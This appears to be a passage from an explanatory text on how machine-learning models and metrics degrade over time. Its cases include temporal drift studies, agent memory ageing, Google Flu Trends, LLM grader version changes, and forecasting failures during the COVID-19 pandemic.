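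Such a test needs many more patients when the effect is small. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the hospital would need about 120 patients in each group to detect a fall from 30% to 15%, and about 10,000 in each group to detect a fall from 30% to 28.2%.

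## How slow change in the world and in the measuring tools adds up

A model can also get worse even when nobody games it, attacks it or acts on its predictions. Prices rise, vocabulary shifts and hospitals change how they keep records, until the model's training data no longer resemble the cases it handles. The tools that produce the metric can change too. If a language model grades a chatbot's answers and the grading model's provider replaces it with a newer version, the scores may change even though the chatbot hasn't.

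### What the 91% figure counts

The often-quoted finding that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The study paired four standard types of model (penalised linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) with 32 data sets, and found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. The models predicted the next day's temperature or humidity in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports, and the next day's closing prices of 11 stocks.

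The researchers left out series with abrupt jumps and kept only pairs in which the model at first explained 70–90% of the variation in the outcome. To test a pair, they simulated 20,000 launches on random dates. Each time, they trained the model on the year before launch, tested it again after a random delay, and calculated

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at launch

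The 91% is the share of pairs that showed any degradation, about 116 of 128. It doesn't mean that models lost 91% of their accuracy, or that 91% of models in commercial use decay. Vela and colleagues don't say how large a loss had to be to count. Of the 32 data sets, 26 concern flights or stocks, so other fields barely affect the total. The ratio can also rise because prediction has become harder for every model, old or new. For example, if a share price doubles and forecasts stay wrong by the same percentage, the squared error in dollars quadruples.

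The patterns of ageing are more informative than the total:

- Gradual: the error rises slowly, and sometimes falls back.
- Explosive: the error stays low for a long time and then shoots up. On one weather data set, the neural network was accurate for a year before it began to fail, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout.
- Increasingly variable: the typical error stays low, but the gap between good and bad predictions widens. Someone who tracks only the median would miss this.
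- Seasonal: the error rises and falls over the year. A neural network trained on three months of weather had a stronger cycle and higher peaks than one trained on a full year.

Steady change can cause sudden failure. Suppose a supermarket uses a random forest to forecast a product's weekly sales. A random forest averages past outcomes, so it can never predict more than the highest sales in its training data, say 1,000 units. If sales start at 800 units and grow by 10 a week, the forecasts can be accurate for 20 weeks. After that they fall short by 10 units, then 20, then 30, even though sales are still growing at the same rate.

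Vela and colleagues have good evidence that the same drift in the data can ruin one model and leave another unharmed, and they conclude that drift cannot by itself explain ageing. But an unchanged model's expected error stays the same as long as P(x, y) does, so the data must have changed whenever a model really aged, even if a chart of the outcome looked stable.

### Comparing a stale model with a fresh one

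In an earlier study, *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of staleness from the effect of harder test data by fixing a test period and comparing models trained on different periods. They used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and trained it further on labelled examples for each of eight tasks.

Let S(t′→t) be the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t. They calculate

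D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] × sign(t′ − t)

The last factor is −1 if the training data are older than the test data and +1 if they are newer. Models do worse in both directions, so a plain chart of losses would be V-shaped, and a straight line through it could be nearly flat. Flipping the sign on one side turns the V into a slope. Here is an invented example for tweets from 2018:

| Training year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
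|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on 2018 tweets | 70 | 76 | 80 | 77 | 72 |
| D | −10 | −4 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The best-fitting line through the bottom row rises by 4.3 points a year, so performance falls by about 4.3 points for each year of mismatch. The temporal degradation score is the average of these slopes over all test periods.

The yearly loss in performance ranged from 7.72 points for identifying a politician's party from a tweet to 0.26 for predicting the star rating in a Yelp review. The type of text was not the only influence, because another task on tweets, sorting names into people, places and organisations, lost only 0.96 points a year. These rates are now mainly of historical interest because they were measured on GPT-2, which was far weaker than current models.

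A model trained on political tweets from 2015 had an F1 of 91.4 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, a drop of 43 points. A model trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0 on tweets from that year, so retraining could have recovered about 30 of the 43 points, and the rest reflects a harder test. Retraining would have required new labels. When Luu and colleagues gave the language model unlabelled tweets from 2020 but kept the 2015 labels, its score rose only from 48.4 to 50.8.

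### Eight years of suicide-risk models

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, made a similar comparison in medicine. Their models predicted which mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, would attempt suicide within a year. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so they measured ageing as the share of a fresh model's advantage over guessing that an older model had lost:

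loss = (AUC of fresh model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of fresh model − 0.5)

| Training method | Average AUC when fresh | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.57% | 7.65% |
| Pooling all past data | 0.800 | 5.14% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 6.46% | 18.0% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.47% | 5.16% |

ADAPT, the researchers' own method, fits a separate model to each past year and treats mixtures of these models as possible futures if they still predict current patients reasonably well. It chooses the model that does best in the worst of those futures. TransGLM borrows from similar past years, and maximin guards against the worst mixture of past years, even if that mixture is outdated.

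The percentages look larger than the changes in AUC. A model that starts at 0.80 and loses 12.1% falls to about 0.76. A slow rate of decay is also a poor reason to choose a model. Maximin lost the least over eight years, but its AUC was 0.73 when new. If ADAPT starts at 0.815 and loses 7.65%, its AUC is still well above that, at about 0.79.

Some of the loss may come from changes in record-keeping. The researchers used diagnostic codes to identify suicide attempts and many of the warning signs, and American hospitals switched from the ICD-9 coding system to ICD-10 in 2015. A model can therefore lose accuracy because hospitals describe the same patients differently. Xiong and colleagues also warn that their method assumes future shifts will resemble past ones, an assumption that an event such as a new pandemic would violate.

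### Agents that age as their memory fills

An AI agent can get worse even if its weights never change, because it keeps adding to its own memory. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) introduce AgingBench, a benchmark for this, in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. They planted facts in simulated conversations lasting 50 sessions and questioned agents about those facts at intervals. The agents used ten memory systems, of which the table shows four, all run with the model GPT-6-luna.

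| Memory system | Facts missing from memory at the end | Accuracy lost on facts still in memory | Updated facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| Consolidating | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
| Self-managed | 9% | 3 points | 6% |

Naive RAG stores every conversation and searches for relevant passages. It never loses a fact, but as similar facts pile up, the search more often returns the wrong one, such as another person's budget. The consolidating system keeps rewriting its notes to fit a limited space. It tracks recent updates well but loses almost everything else. The self-managed system, in which the model writes its own notes, did well here, but with the weaker GPT-4o-mini it lost 76% of the facts.

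These failures are hard to notice. With GPT-4o-mini and naive RAG, the agent rarely declined to answer, and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. A company that counted answered questions would have seen little change while accuracy fell. The prompt asked for a bare value, which discouraged the agent from admitting that it didn't know. But when the researchers asked for a task that depended on a remembered fact, such as drafting an email, most of the failed replies still looked complete. Testing a newly installed copy of the agent would not reveal the problem, because its memory would be empty.

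### Google Flu Trends

Both the disease and the measuring tool changed while Google Flu Trends was in use. Google launched it in 2008 to show current flu levels before official figures arrived. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness, but with a delay of a week or two. Google searched 50 million common queries for those whose popularity best matched the CDC's figures, and built a model from 45 of them.

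The match was partly a seasonal coincidence. With 50 million candidates and only 1,152 data points to fit, many queries would match just because people make them in winter. The developers removed some obvious cases, such as searches about high-school basketball. In spring 2009, a new H1N1 flu virus spread outside the usual season. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the model missed the first wave. Google revised the model that year, increasing the number of queries to about 160.

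The revised model erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and, at one point the following winter, more than double the CDC's figure. A simple forecast from older CDC data and the time of year had an average error of 0.31 percentage points in the period tested, compared with 0.49 for Google's model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information. Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014 and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

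Researchers disagree about the cause. The review *Social media* attributes the overestimates to news coverage, which prompted healthy people to search, and to illnesses with similar symptoms. News coverage could explain one winter of overestimates, but it is a weaker explanation for two years of errors, especially since the model had performed adequately during earlier flu scares.

Changes to Google's search engine may also explain the model's errors. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting related searches, which could lead someone who typed "flu" to search for treatments. In February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. If this explanation is right, the same amount of flu was producing more flu-related searches,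 so the old formula overestimated flu. The June 2011 change came shortly before the long run of overestimates, but the February 2012 change came too late to have started it. Google never published its list of 45 queries, so outsiders could not test the explanation directly.

*Psychological AI* attributes the failure to the decision to make the model more complex when flu itself was unstable. This is consistent with the search-engine explanation, since a model that uses more queries has more ways to go wrong when search habits change.

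The failure also became, perhaps unfairly, a symbol of the limits of big data. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Twitter*, a reply to critics of their work on the case, stressed that such problems are not inherent to the field. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, point out that most studies had judged Google's estimates against the CDC's final figures, though health officials had only provisional ones at the time. The mean squared error of Google's estimates was about 2.5 times that of the provisional figures outside the 2012–13 season, and 33 times during it.

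Kandula and Shaman then corrected each estimate using the latest Google and CDC figures, which reduced the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The worst failure was therefore largely avoidable without knowing its cause, because reliable figures still arrived, though a few weeks late.

### When the automated grader changes

Many companies now use a language model to grade the output of their AI systems, which makes the grader part of the metric. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers may retire old versions or update models without notice, so a grader that once agreed with human judges needs repeated checks.

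Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much a new version can matter. Twelve models graded the same 977 Portuguese student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, which allowed five comparisons between an older and a newer version:

| Change of grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
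| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that upgraded from Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and then to 4.6 would have seen its students' scores rise and then fall sharply, even though the essays were the same. The 133-point fall is about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. It is the "constant error" that Campbell warned about, and checking the correlation with human scores would not have revealed it, because the correlation was 0.51 before the change and 0.53 after.

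Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so the model never graded the English essays. All the models ran on one cloud platform, and Sunkavalli could not separate the effects of new weights from those of other changes to the service, though the distinction hardly matters to a company whose scores have just changed.

A new grader can also do more damage than shifting the average score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three openly available models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of its top-30% selection differed from the previous version's. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading its comments might have thought it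 was working. Mistral Small 3.2 could still distinguish good from bad when reviewing code.

Subtracting a constant can correct a uniform shift in scores, but it can't restore a ranking that the new grader has changed or distinctions that it no longer makes. A company also can't assume that a newer grader is better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a robust improvement from only one increase in size among the Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and none from successive releases of MiniMax, another company's model.

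### Why a frozen test set misses other changes

A frozen test set with human labels works well for detecting a changed grader. The answers and the human scores stay fixed, so if the grader's scores move by more than chance, the grader has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) deliberately switched the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a monitor based on this idea correctly identified the grader as the source of the change in all 60 runs. But Li proves that a change in the product or in its users' questions does not affect these fixed items.

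The score only measures how often the model's answers match the stored ones, so it doesn't change when customers start asking different questions. That is why the attack detector in the earlier example kept scoring 95% while its real recall fell to 62%.

The stored answers can become wrong too. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions in the telecoms company's test set ask about refunds, and the company changes its refund policy, making all 100 stored answers out of date. The old bot answers 90% of each kind of question correctly by the old rules, so it still scores 90%. A retrained bot that is equally good under the new rules scores about 81%, because its correct refund answers are marked as mistakes. If the company chose between them by test score, it would keep the old bot, which gives customers outdated refund advice.

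A change in the goal is even harder to detect, because every stored answer may still be correct. Suppose the company decides that customers should be able to follow the bot's instructions without help. The old labels record only whether the instructions were right. Even if the company updated the mix of questions and corrected the refund answers, the test would not measure whether customers could follow the instructions. Someone would have to judge the answers again by the new standard.

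## The COVID-19 shock to forecasting and supply-chain models

Instacart, an American delivery company whose workers collect customers' orders from ordinary supermarkets, used a model to predict which groceries were in stock. In mid-March 2020, the company's metric for the model suddenly fell from 93% to 61%, and by early June it had recovered only to about 85%, according to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020). If the metric is the share of correct predictions, the error rate rose from 7% to 39%, and in June it was still about twice its old level.

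The model had been trained on weeks in which customers bought toilet paper only occasionally, but almost overnight they began to stockpile it, along with wipes, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese. In May 2020, Heaven reported in *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* that products related to the virus had filled Amazon's top ten search terms in several countries in less than a week. Companies had days to react to this change, rather than the months that slow degradation can allow.

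During the pandemic, concept drift and input shift happened together. The same product in the same store at the same hour was now more likely to be missing from the shelf, which is concept drift. The mix of customers also changed, which is input shift. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) notes that online grocery shoppers had mostly been tech-savvy city dwellers, and that a much broader group began ordering when the pandemic started.

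### A sound metric and a failing model

Instacart could see the failure because its shoppers check the shelves. They mark each item they look for as "found" or "not found", and the company can compare those marks with the model's predictions. The marks reflected what was in stores that week, so the metric fell when the model's predictions got worse. A fixed test set of orders from February would have shown no change.

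The marks were an imperfect record of what was in stock. Instacart took on hundreds of thousands of new shoppers early in the pandemic, and someone who doesn't know a store may mark an item "not found" when it is in another aisle. Some of the 32-point drop may therefore reflect worse searching, but shortages were so widespread that this is unlikely to explain much of it.

Instacart's engineers cut the model's training data from several weeks of marks to no more than ten days. They also began to recalculate each item's chance of being in stock every hour instead of every three hours. If a store sold out of soda just after an update, the app could now show the old prediction for no more than an hour, rather than nearly three. The engineers also adjusted the model's settings. Vanian gives no figures for the separate effects of these changes, and stores were restocking in the same months, so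 some of the recovery to 85% might have happened anyway.

Instacart later found a way to respond without retraining its model. *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* describes thresholds for the probability that an item is in stock, below which customers can't order it. Engineers can raise the threshold for one retailer, location or type of product while the model catches up.

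A higher threshold also makes it easier to misread one of Instacart's metrics, the share of ordered items that shoppers find. Suppose a store sells 100 products, and customers order them equally often. Shoppers have a 95% chance of finding 60 of them and a 50% chance of finding the other 40. If the app offers everything, shoppers find 77% of what customers order. If it hides the 40 doubtful products, they find 95%, although the model is no better and about 20 of the hidden products are on the shelf at any time. Instacart therefore has to track how much it offers as well as how much shoppers find. Hiding products also prevents Instacart from learning whether they were in stock, because shoppers only look for items that customers order, just as a lender can't observe whether applicants it refused would have repaid a loan.

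Instacart checked whether the share of items found was related to repeat orders, which it cared about more. Customers whose orders had every item found were twice as likely to order again as those with a low found rate, and the effect was stronger for new customers. The company ran experiments as well as analysing past orders, but the twofold difference may not be entirely due to missing items. People who order a few common products are more likely to get everything, and they may differ from other customers in other ways.

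### Fresh data or plentiful data

Instacart's engineers described the choice of ten days as a trade-off between the freshness of the data and its volume. A simple case shows how the trade-off works. A shop wants to estimate a product's average daily sales. Sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20 units, and ten days ago the average jumped. If the shop averages the last n days, and n is at least ten, then

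expected squared error = (jump × share of the n days that are old)² + 20²/n

Including the old days pulls the estimate towards the old average, but it also reduces the effect of chance because the estimate uses more days. The table gives the square root of the expected squared error.

| Size of the jump | Typical error using 10 days | Typical error using 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 6.3 | 41.2 |
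| 5 units | 6.3 | 4.9 |

Old data still help after a small change in conditions but do far more harm than good after a large one. Instacart could discard old data because it made predictions for hundreds of millions of items and received many new observations every day. A business with fewer observations might find that ten days of data were mostly noise.

DoorDash, an American restaurant-delivery company, responded to the pandemic by training its demand model on more old data rather than less. The model predicts how many orders each area will receive in each half-hour, so that the company can attract enough drivers. It had learned that people tend to eat out more from March to May, and it severely underpredicted demand once restaurants closed their dining rooms. Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*, expected old data to make the model less accurate.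 But using less data from before the pandemic, or from its chaotic first weeks, either made no real difference or made the model worse. Extending the training data from eight weeks to a full year improved it significantly.

One likely reason is that DoorDash's model takes recent demand as an input. The number of orders an area received three days ago and two weeks ago indicates its current level of demand, so the model only has to learn from its training data how demand usually follows from recent demand, the day of the week and the time until dinner. A year of examples is better for that than eight weeks. DoorDash also ran its tests later, when demand had become more predictable.

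In a three-week test, the new model stayed within DoorDash's target range 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the old one. The improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone, because Cai had also aimed the model at the middle of the range instead of the top, and had replaced raw dates and times with the day of the week and the distance from mealtimes.

As a compromise, Adulyasak and colleagues recommend dividing past data into the period before the pandemic, the weeks of panic buying and the steadier period afterwards, then trying different proportions of each. They note that much behaviour survived the pandemic, since people who buy hot dogs still buy buns. Some new habits, such as ordering groceries online, were also likely to last, while paying exorbitant prices for hand sanitiser was not. They cite DoorDash's post in describing this method, but DoorDash found no benefit from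 sampling less of the older data. The advice to experiment is sound, but there is little evidence here that a carefully balanced mixture beats using all the data.

### When sales stop measuring demand

Many retailers had a different problem in the same months because they judged their forecasts against sales. Suppose a shop stocks 40 packs of toilet paper a day and normally has 35 customers who each want one. It sells 35, so sales equal demand. When panic buying begins, 100 customers each want a pack, and the shop sells 40 and turns 60 people away. Demand has nearly tripled, but recorded sales have risen by only 14%.

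Recorded sales can't exceed stock:

sales = the smaller of demand and stock

Statisticians call such data censored, because the records show only that demand was at least 40. Suppose the shop is comparing two forecasting models for that day.

| Forecast | Error against recorded sales | Error against real demand |
|---|---|---|
| 40 packs | 0 | 60 |
| 100 packs | 60 | 0 |

When a shop stocks 40 packs and sells out, a forecast of 40 scores as perfect against sales, while a correct forecast of the higher demand scores as an error. Sales had been a good measure of demand as long as the shelf never emptied, so the metric decayed without anyone gaming it. If the shop trusts the metric, it will order 40 packs again, sell 40 again and record another perfect forecast. Retraining the model on these sales would teach it to predict the shop's stock instead of demand.

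Adulyasak and colleagues suggest estimating the missing demand from how quickly the product sold while it was available. If the shop is open for ten hours and sells its 40 packs in the first four, it sells ten an hour, which implies demand for 100. This works if customers arrive evenly through the day. In a panic they may queue before the doors open and empty the shelf in an hour, and the same calculation would give 400.

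Shortages also distort the figures for other products. Suppose 20 of the 60 disappointed customers buy a rival brand that usually sells 30 packs. The rival's sales rise to 50, although only 30 people preferred it. A retailer that corrects the first brand's figure but not the rival's will count those 20 people twice. Choice models, which Adulyasak and colleagues also recommend, are designed to avoid this double counting by estimating what customers buy when they can't get what they wanted. The estimates rely on past patterns of switching, which may not hold when most of the aisle is empty.

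Purchase limits make sales an even poorer guide to what people want. If a shop allows one pack per person, a family that wants three appears in the records as wanting one. The limit may still be a good policy, because it shares out scarce goods and gives the shop time to restock.

Some familiar metrics changed meaning during the pandemic, even where shelves stayed full. Adulyasak and colleagues describe software that chooses promotions partly by basket size, the amount a customer buys per visit. In the pandemic, people visited supermarkets less often and bought more each time. A household that used to spend $50 twice a week might instead spend $100 once, doubling its basket size without changing its weekly spending. The software could attribute the increase to whatever promotion was running that week and recommend it again.

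### How panic travelled up the supply chain

A shop's orders to its wholesaler can exaggerate demand, and its sales can understate it. Suppose the shop and the wholesaler both expect next week's demand to equal this week's, and both try to end the week with enough stock for two weeks of expected demand. Deliveries arrive within the week. For one week, shoppers buy 150 packs instead of the usual 100.

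| Week | Shoppers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders from factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Panic | 150 | 250 | 550 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the panic week, the shop replaces the 150 packs it sold and orders another 100, because two weeks' stock now means 300 packs instead of 200. The wholesaler then treats the order for 250 as real demand and does the same thing on a larger scale. When shoppers return to normal, both firms have too much stock and order nothing. Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect.

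A factory that judges its forecasts against incoming orders would see demand rise to five and a half times its usual level and then fall to zero. Neither figure is much use for planning production. Households may have used no more toilet paper than usual in the panic week. If so, they stored the extra 50 packs and would buy less later.

The two distortions can happen at once, so a manufacturer can't correct its data with a single adjustment. An order for 250 packs may come from a shop that turned hundreds of people away, or from one that is filling a storeroom. To tell the difference, the manufacturer needs to know what shoppers bought and when the shelves were empty.

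### How badly supply-chain forecasts did

Accounts from the time varied. Heaven quotes a consultancy that said "automation is in tailspin", while other firms reported that their systems were just about holding up with occasional manual corrections. Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, reported on a survey of 587 supply-chain executives by Reuters Events and CalAmp, a company that sells tracking technology. Of the 202 shippers surveyed, 51% named unclear consumer demand as their biggest bottleneck. The survey is good evidence that companies were worried about demand, but it didn't measure forecast accuracy.

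E2open offers figures from a study covering more than $200 billion of fast-moving consumer goods:

- Demand-planning error rose by more than 20%.
- Extreme error, where forecasts were more than double shipments or less than half of them, rose by more than 33%.
- Service levels, which broadly measure how much of what customers order arrives as promised, fell from 99% to 83%.

E2open sells forecasting software and uses the same announcement to promote forecasting with AI and real-time data. It says in one place that this approach reduces error by 32% and in another by "more than one-third", a small discrepancy that is a reason to treat the figures as approximate. The 20% and 33% are also relative increases, so a 20% rise would take a typical error of, say, 40% to 48%.

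E2open's definition of extreme error is also a problem because it compares forecasts with shipments. Suppose customers order 100 units and a manufacturer can ship only 83. A forecast of 100 matches demand exactly but is 20% higher than shipments. If the manufacturer can ship only 45, the same forecast counts as an extreme error. Some of the reported increase may therefore come from shortages of goods rather than bad forecasts. The fall in service levels is similarly ambiguous, since a factory with half its staff off sick will deliver late however well it predicted demand.

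Companies often fell back on human judgement. John Aloysius, who studies supply chains at the University of Arkansas, told Supply Chain Dive that people, unlike the models, could read the news and work out that sales of cleaning supplies would rise and sales of clothes would fall. But he warned that people didn't really know what would happen either. They could get the direction right, but a shop also has to estimate the size of the change to decide how much bleach to order.

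### What the French lockdown did to electricity forecasts

Electricity use provides better evidence about forecast errors than retail sales, which can understate demand when shelves are empty. Unless there is a power cut, people use as much electricity as they want and meters record it. Producers need good forecasts because they can store little electricity compared with what people use.

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested several forecasting methods on French demand, measured every half-hour. All three work for EDF, the country's main electricity provider. They scored each method by its mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

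MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |actual − forecast| / actual

The vertical bars remove the sign of each error, so a forecast that is too high can't cancel one that is too low. If two forecasts are 55 and 48 gigawatts and actual demand is 50 both times, the errors are 10% and 4%, and the MAPE is their average, 7%.

Their standard model adds up the effects of temperature, time of year, day of the week and recent demand. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019.

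| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Filter not told of the break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Filter told of the break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Standard model plus Italy's pattern | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| The same, then adjusted to French data | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |

The standard model kept predicting too much demand, because offices and factories had closed and demand every day had begun to look like a Saturday's. Its percentage error more than tripled in the first month. Part of that rise came from the metric itself, because the same error in megawatts is a larger percentage when demand is low. The study's root mean squared error also showed that the model had become much worse, rising from 1,085 to 2,961 megawatts, a factor of about 2.7.

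The filter in the table is a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as new observations arrive. It keeps the effects that the standard model has learned but changes how much weight each one gets. After every observation it makes a correction:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (actual − forecast)

With a single quantity to estimate, the gain is

gain = P / (P + σ²)

P is the variance of the error in the filter's estimate, and σ² is the variance of ordinary noise in demand. When P is small relative to σ², the filter treats an unexpected demand figure mostly as noise and barely changes its estimate. A larger P makes the estimate change more.

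Suppose the filter's estimate is 60 gigawatts and demand turns out to be 50. Let σ² be 4, so demand normally varies by about 2 gigawatts. If P is 0.2, the gain is about 0.05, and the estimate moves only to 59.5. At that rate, it would take about two weeks to close half the gap. Forecasters can account for the break by raising P sharply on that date. If P is 36, the gain is 0.9 and the estimate falls to 51 after one observation. P then shrinks to 3.6, so the next gain is about 0.47 and new observations start to move the estimate less. If P stayed at 36, the estimate would keep following every random fluctuation.

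The researchers supplied the date of the break themselves, choosing 16 March, the day before the official lockdown began, because people's behaviour had already changed. A forecaster working at the time would have known that a lockdown was coming but might have been unsure which day to use. The tests also used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in real use would have been somewhat higher for every method.

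### Borrowing Italy's lockdown

On the first day of a lockdown, even a well-designed filter has no data about it. Italy locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues measured how the effects in an Italian model changed. They scaled those changes to the size of French demand and added them to the French model.

Using Italy's pattern helped at once. On 16 and 17 March, it gave a root mean squared error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the standard model and 2,674 for the filter adjusted for the break. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. From mid-April, the model that still followed Italy had an error of 6.09%, about twice that of the standard model, which made no allowance for the lockdown.

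The version that started with Italy's pattern and then adjusted to French data did well in both periods. The Italian data were useful at first but became less so as French data arrived. A company that adopted the Italian pattern after it did extremely well for the first two days, and then stopped checking, would have had worse forecasts than if it had changed nothing.

The French study also found that a model that was inaccurate on its own could improve a combined forecast. The researchers made forecasts as if every day were a Saturday, and the error in the first month was 6.09%, worse than the standard model's. Yet adding these forecasts to a weighted mixture of the other methods cut the mixture's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. The other methods tended to predict too much demand and the Saturday model predicted too little, so their errors partly cancelled. Choosing methods by their individual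 scores would have excluded this useful model. After mid-April, however, including it made the mixture slightly worse.

### American grids, where some errors fell

Forecasts did not get worse everywhere. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations*, compared the day-ahead forecasts of seven regional electricity markets with those of the year before. These are the errors for four of the markets and the average for all seven, with the 2019 figure in brackets:

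| MAPE, 2020 (2019) | California | Midwest | New York | Texas | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3.4% (2.7%) | 2.9% (1.6%) | 2.3% (2.8%) | 1.8% (2.7%) | 3.0% (2.6%) |
| April | 3.9% (2.8%) | 3.0% (1.3%) | 2.7% (3.1%) | 2.3% (2.2%) | 3.1% (2.6%) |
| May | 6.0% (2.7%) | 1.7% (1.3%) | 2.0% (3.2%) | 2.9% (2.3%) | 3.1% (2.4%) |
| June | 4.3% (4.1%) | 2.4% (1.8%) | 2.4% (3.1%) | 2.5% (3.0%) | 2.8% (2.8%) |
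| Early July | 3.9% (3.1%) | 1.7% (1.6%) | 2.0% (2.8%) | 1.4% (2.1%) | 2.4% (2.6%) |

The average error was less than one percentage point higher in the spring, and the difference had disappeared by June. In New York, one of the places the virus hit hardest, forecasts were more accurate in every month than in 2019.

Agdas and Barooah (2020), in *The COVID-19 pandemics impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply*, read the New York data differently. They found that forecast errors rose in the four weeks after the stay-at-home order and that accuracy recovered by May. They looked at the spread of hourly errors and compared those weeks with both January 2020 and the previous spring. The choice of comparison may explain part of the disagreement, since errors can be smaller than a year earlier but larger than in January. It can't explain all of it, because they also report larger errors than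 in the same weeks of 2019.

The two studies also disagree about California. Agdas and Barooah set the state aside because its errors in 2019 had been unusually large, but the table shows nothing unusual about the spring of 2019. The studies' measures can give different results for the same year. Agdas and Barooah averaged the signed errors over each day, which measures bias, so a forecast that was too high in the morning and too low in the evening could look accurate. MAPE measures the size of the errors regardless of their direction.

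Grid operators elsewhere had more trouble forecasting demand. In northern Italy, the operator's average forecast error during the pandemic was about four times its normal level, according to *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021). *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) also reports that operators' errors had been much larger since March 2020, in places such as Germany and California.

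An operator's published forecast may include corrections by its staff, so a low error doesn't prove that the underlying model stayed accurate. EDF's experts had to correct their model's forecasts by hand in the first weeks of the French lockdown. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (Ruan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compares its own models for New York City with the state operator's forecasts, and the models did far worse during lockdown.

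| Model for New York City | Normal period | Lockdown | Lockdown, updated on new data | Lockdown, with mobility data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.10% | 8.63% | 8.73% | 5.25% |
| Random forest | 2.84% | 8.20% | 8.20% | 6.15% |
| Support vector machine | 4.54% | 10.79% | 10.69% | 6.84% |

Updating the models on new observations hardly helped, probably because the test began only two weeks after New York declared an emergency. Adding mobility data, which track people's movements through their phones' locations, reduced the errors by a quarter to two-fifths. The old inputs were the weather, the calendar and past demand, none of which showed whether people were staying at home, so more data of the same kind would have helped less than adding an input that did.

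### Hours, days and months

How quickly forecasters could recover depended partly on label delay, the time it takes to learn the actual outcome. Electricity forecasters can check their predictions against meter readings within hours. Instacart learns whether an item is available when a shopper reaches the shelf, and it needs several days of these records to retrain its model. Economists forecasting gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, wait months.

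| Forecast | Ground truth | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's electricity demand | Meter readings | Within hours |
| Whether a product is in stock | A shopper's mark | Hours or days later, with several days needed for retraining |
| American GDP growth from April to June 2020 | Official estimates | 30 July, with a revised figure on 30 September |

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a "nowcast", a weekly estimate of how fast the American economy is growing in the current quarter. Its model assumes that employment, retail sales, business surveys and other data all reflect a few hidden common factors. When a new figure comes out, the model compares it with what it expected and adjusts the estimate:

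change in nowcast = weight × (published figure − expected figure)

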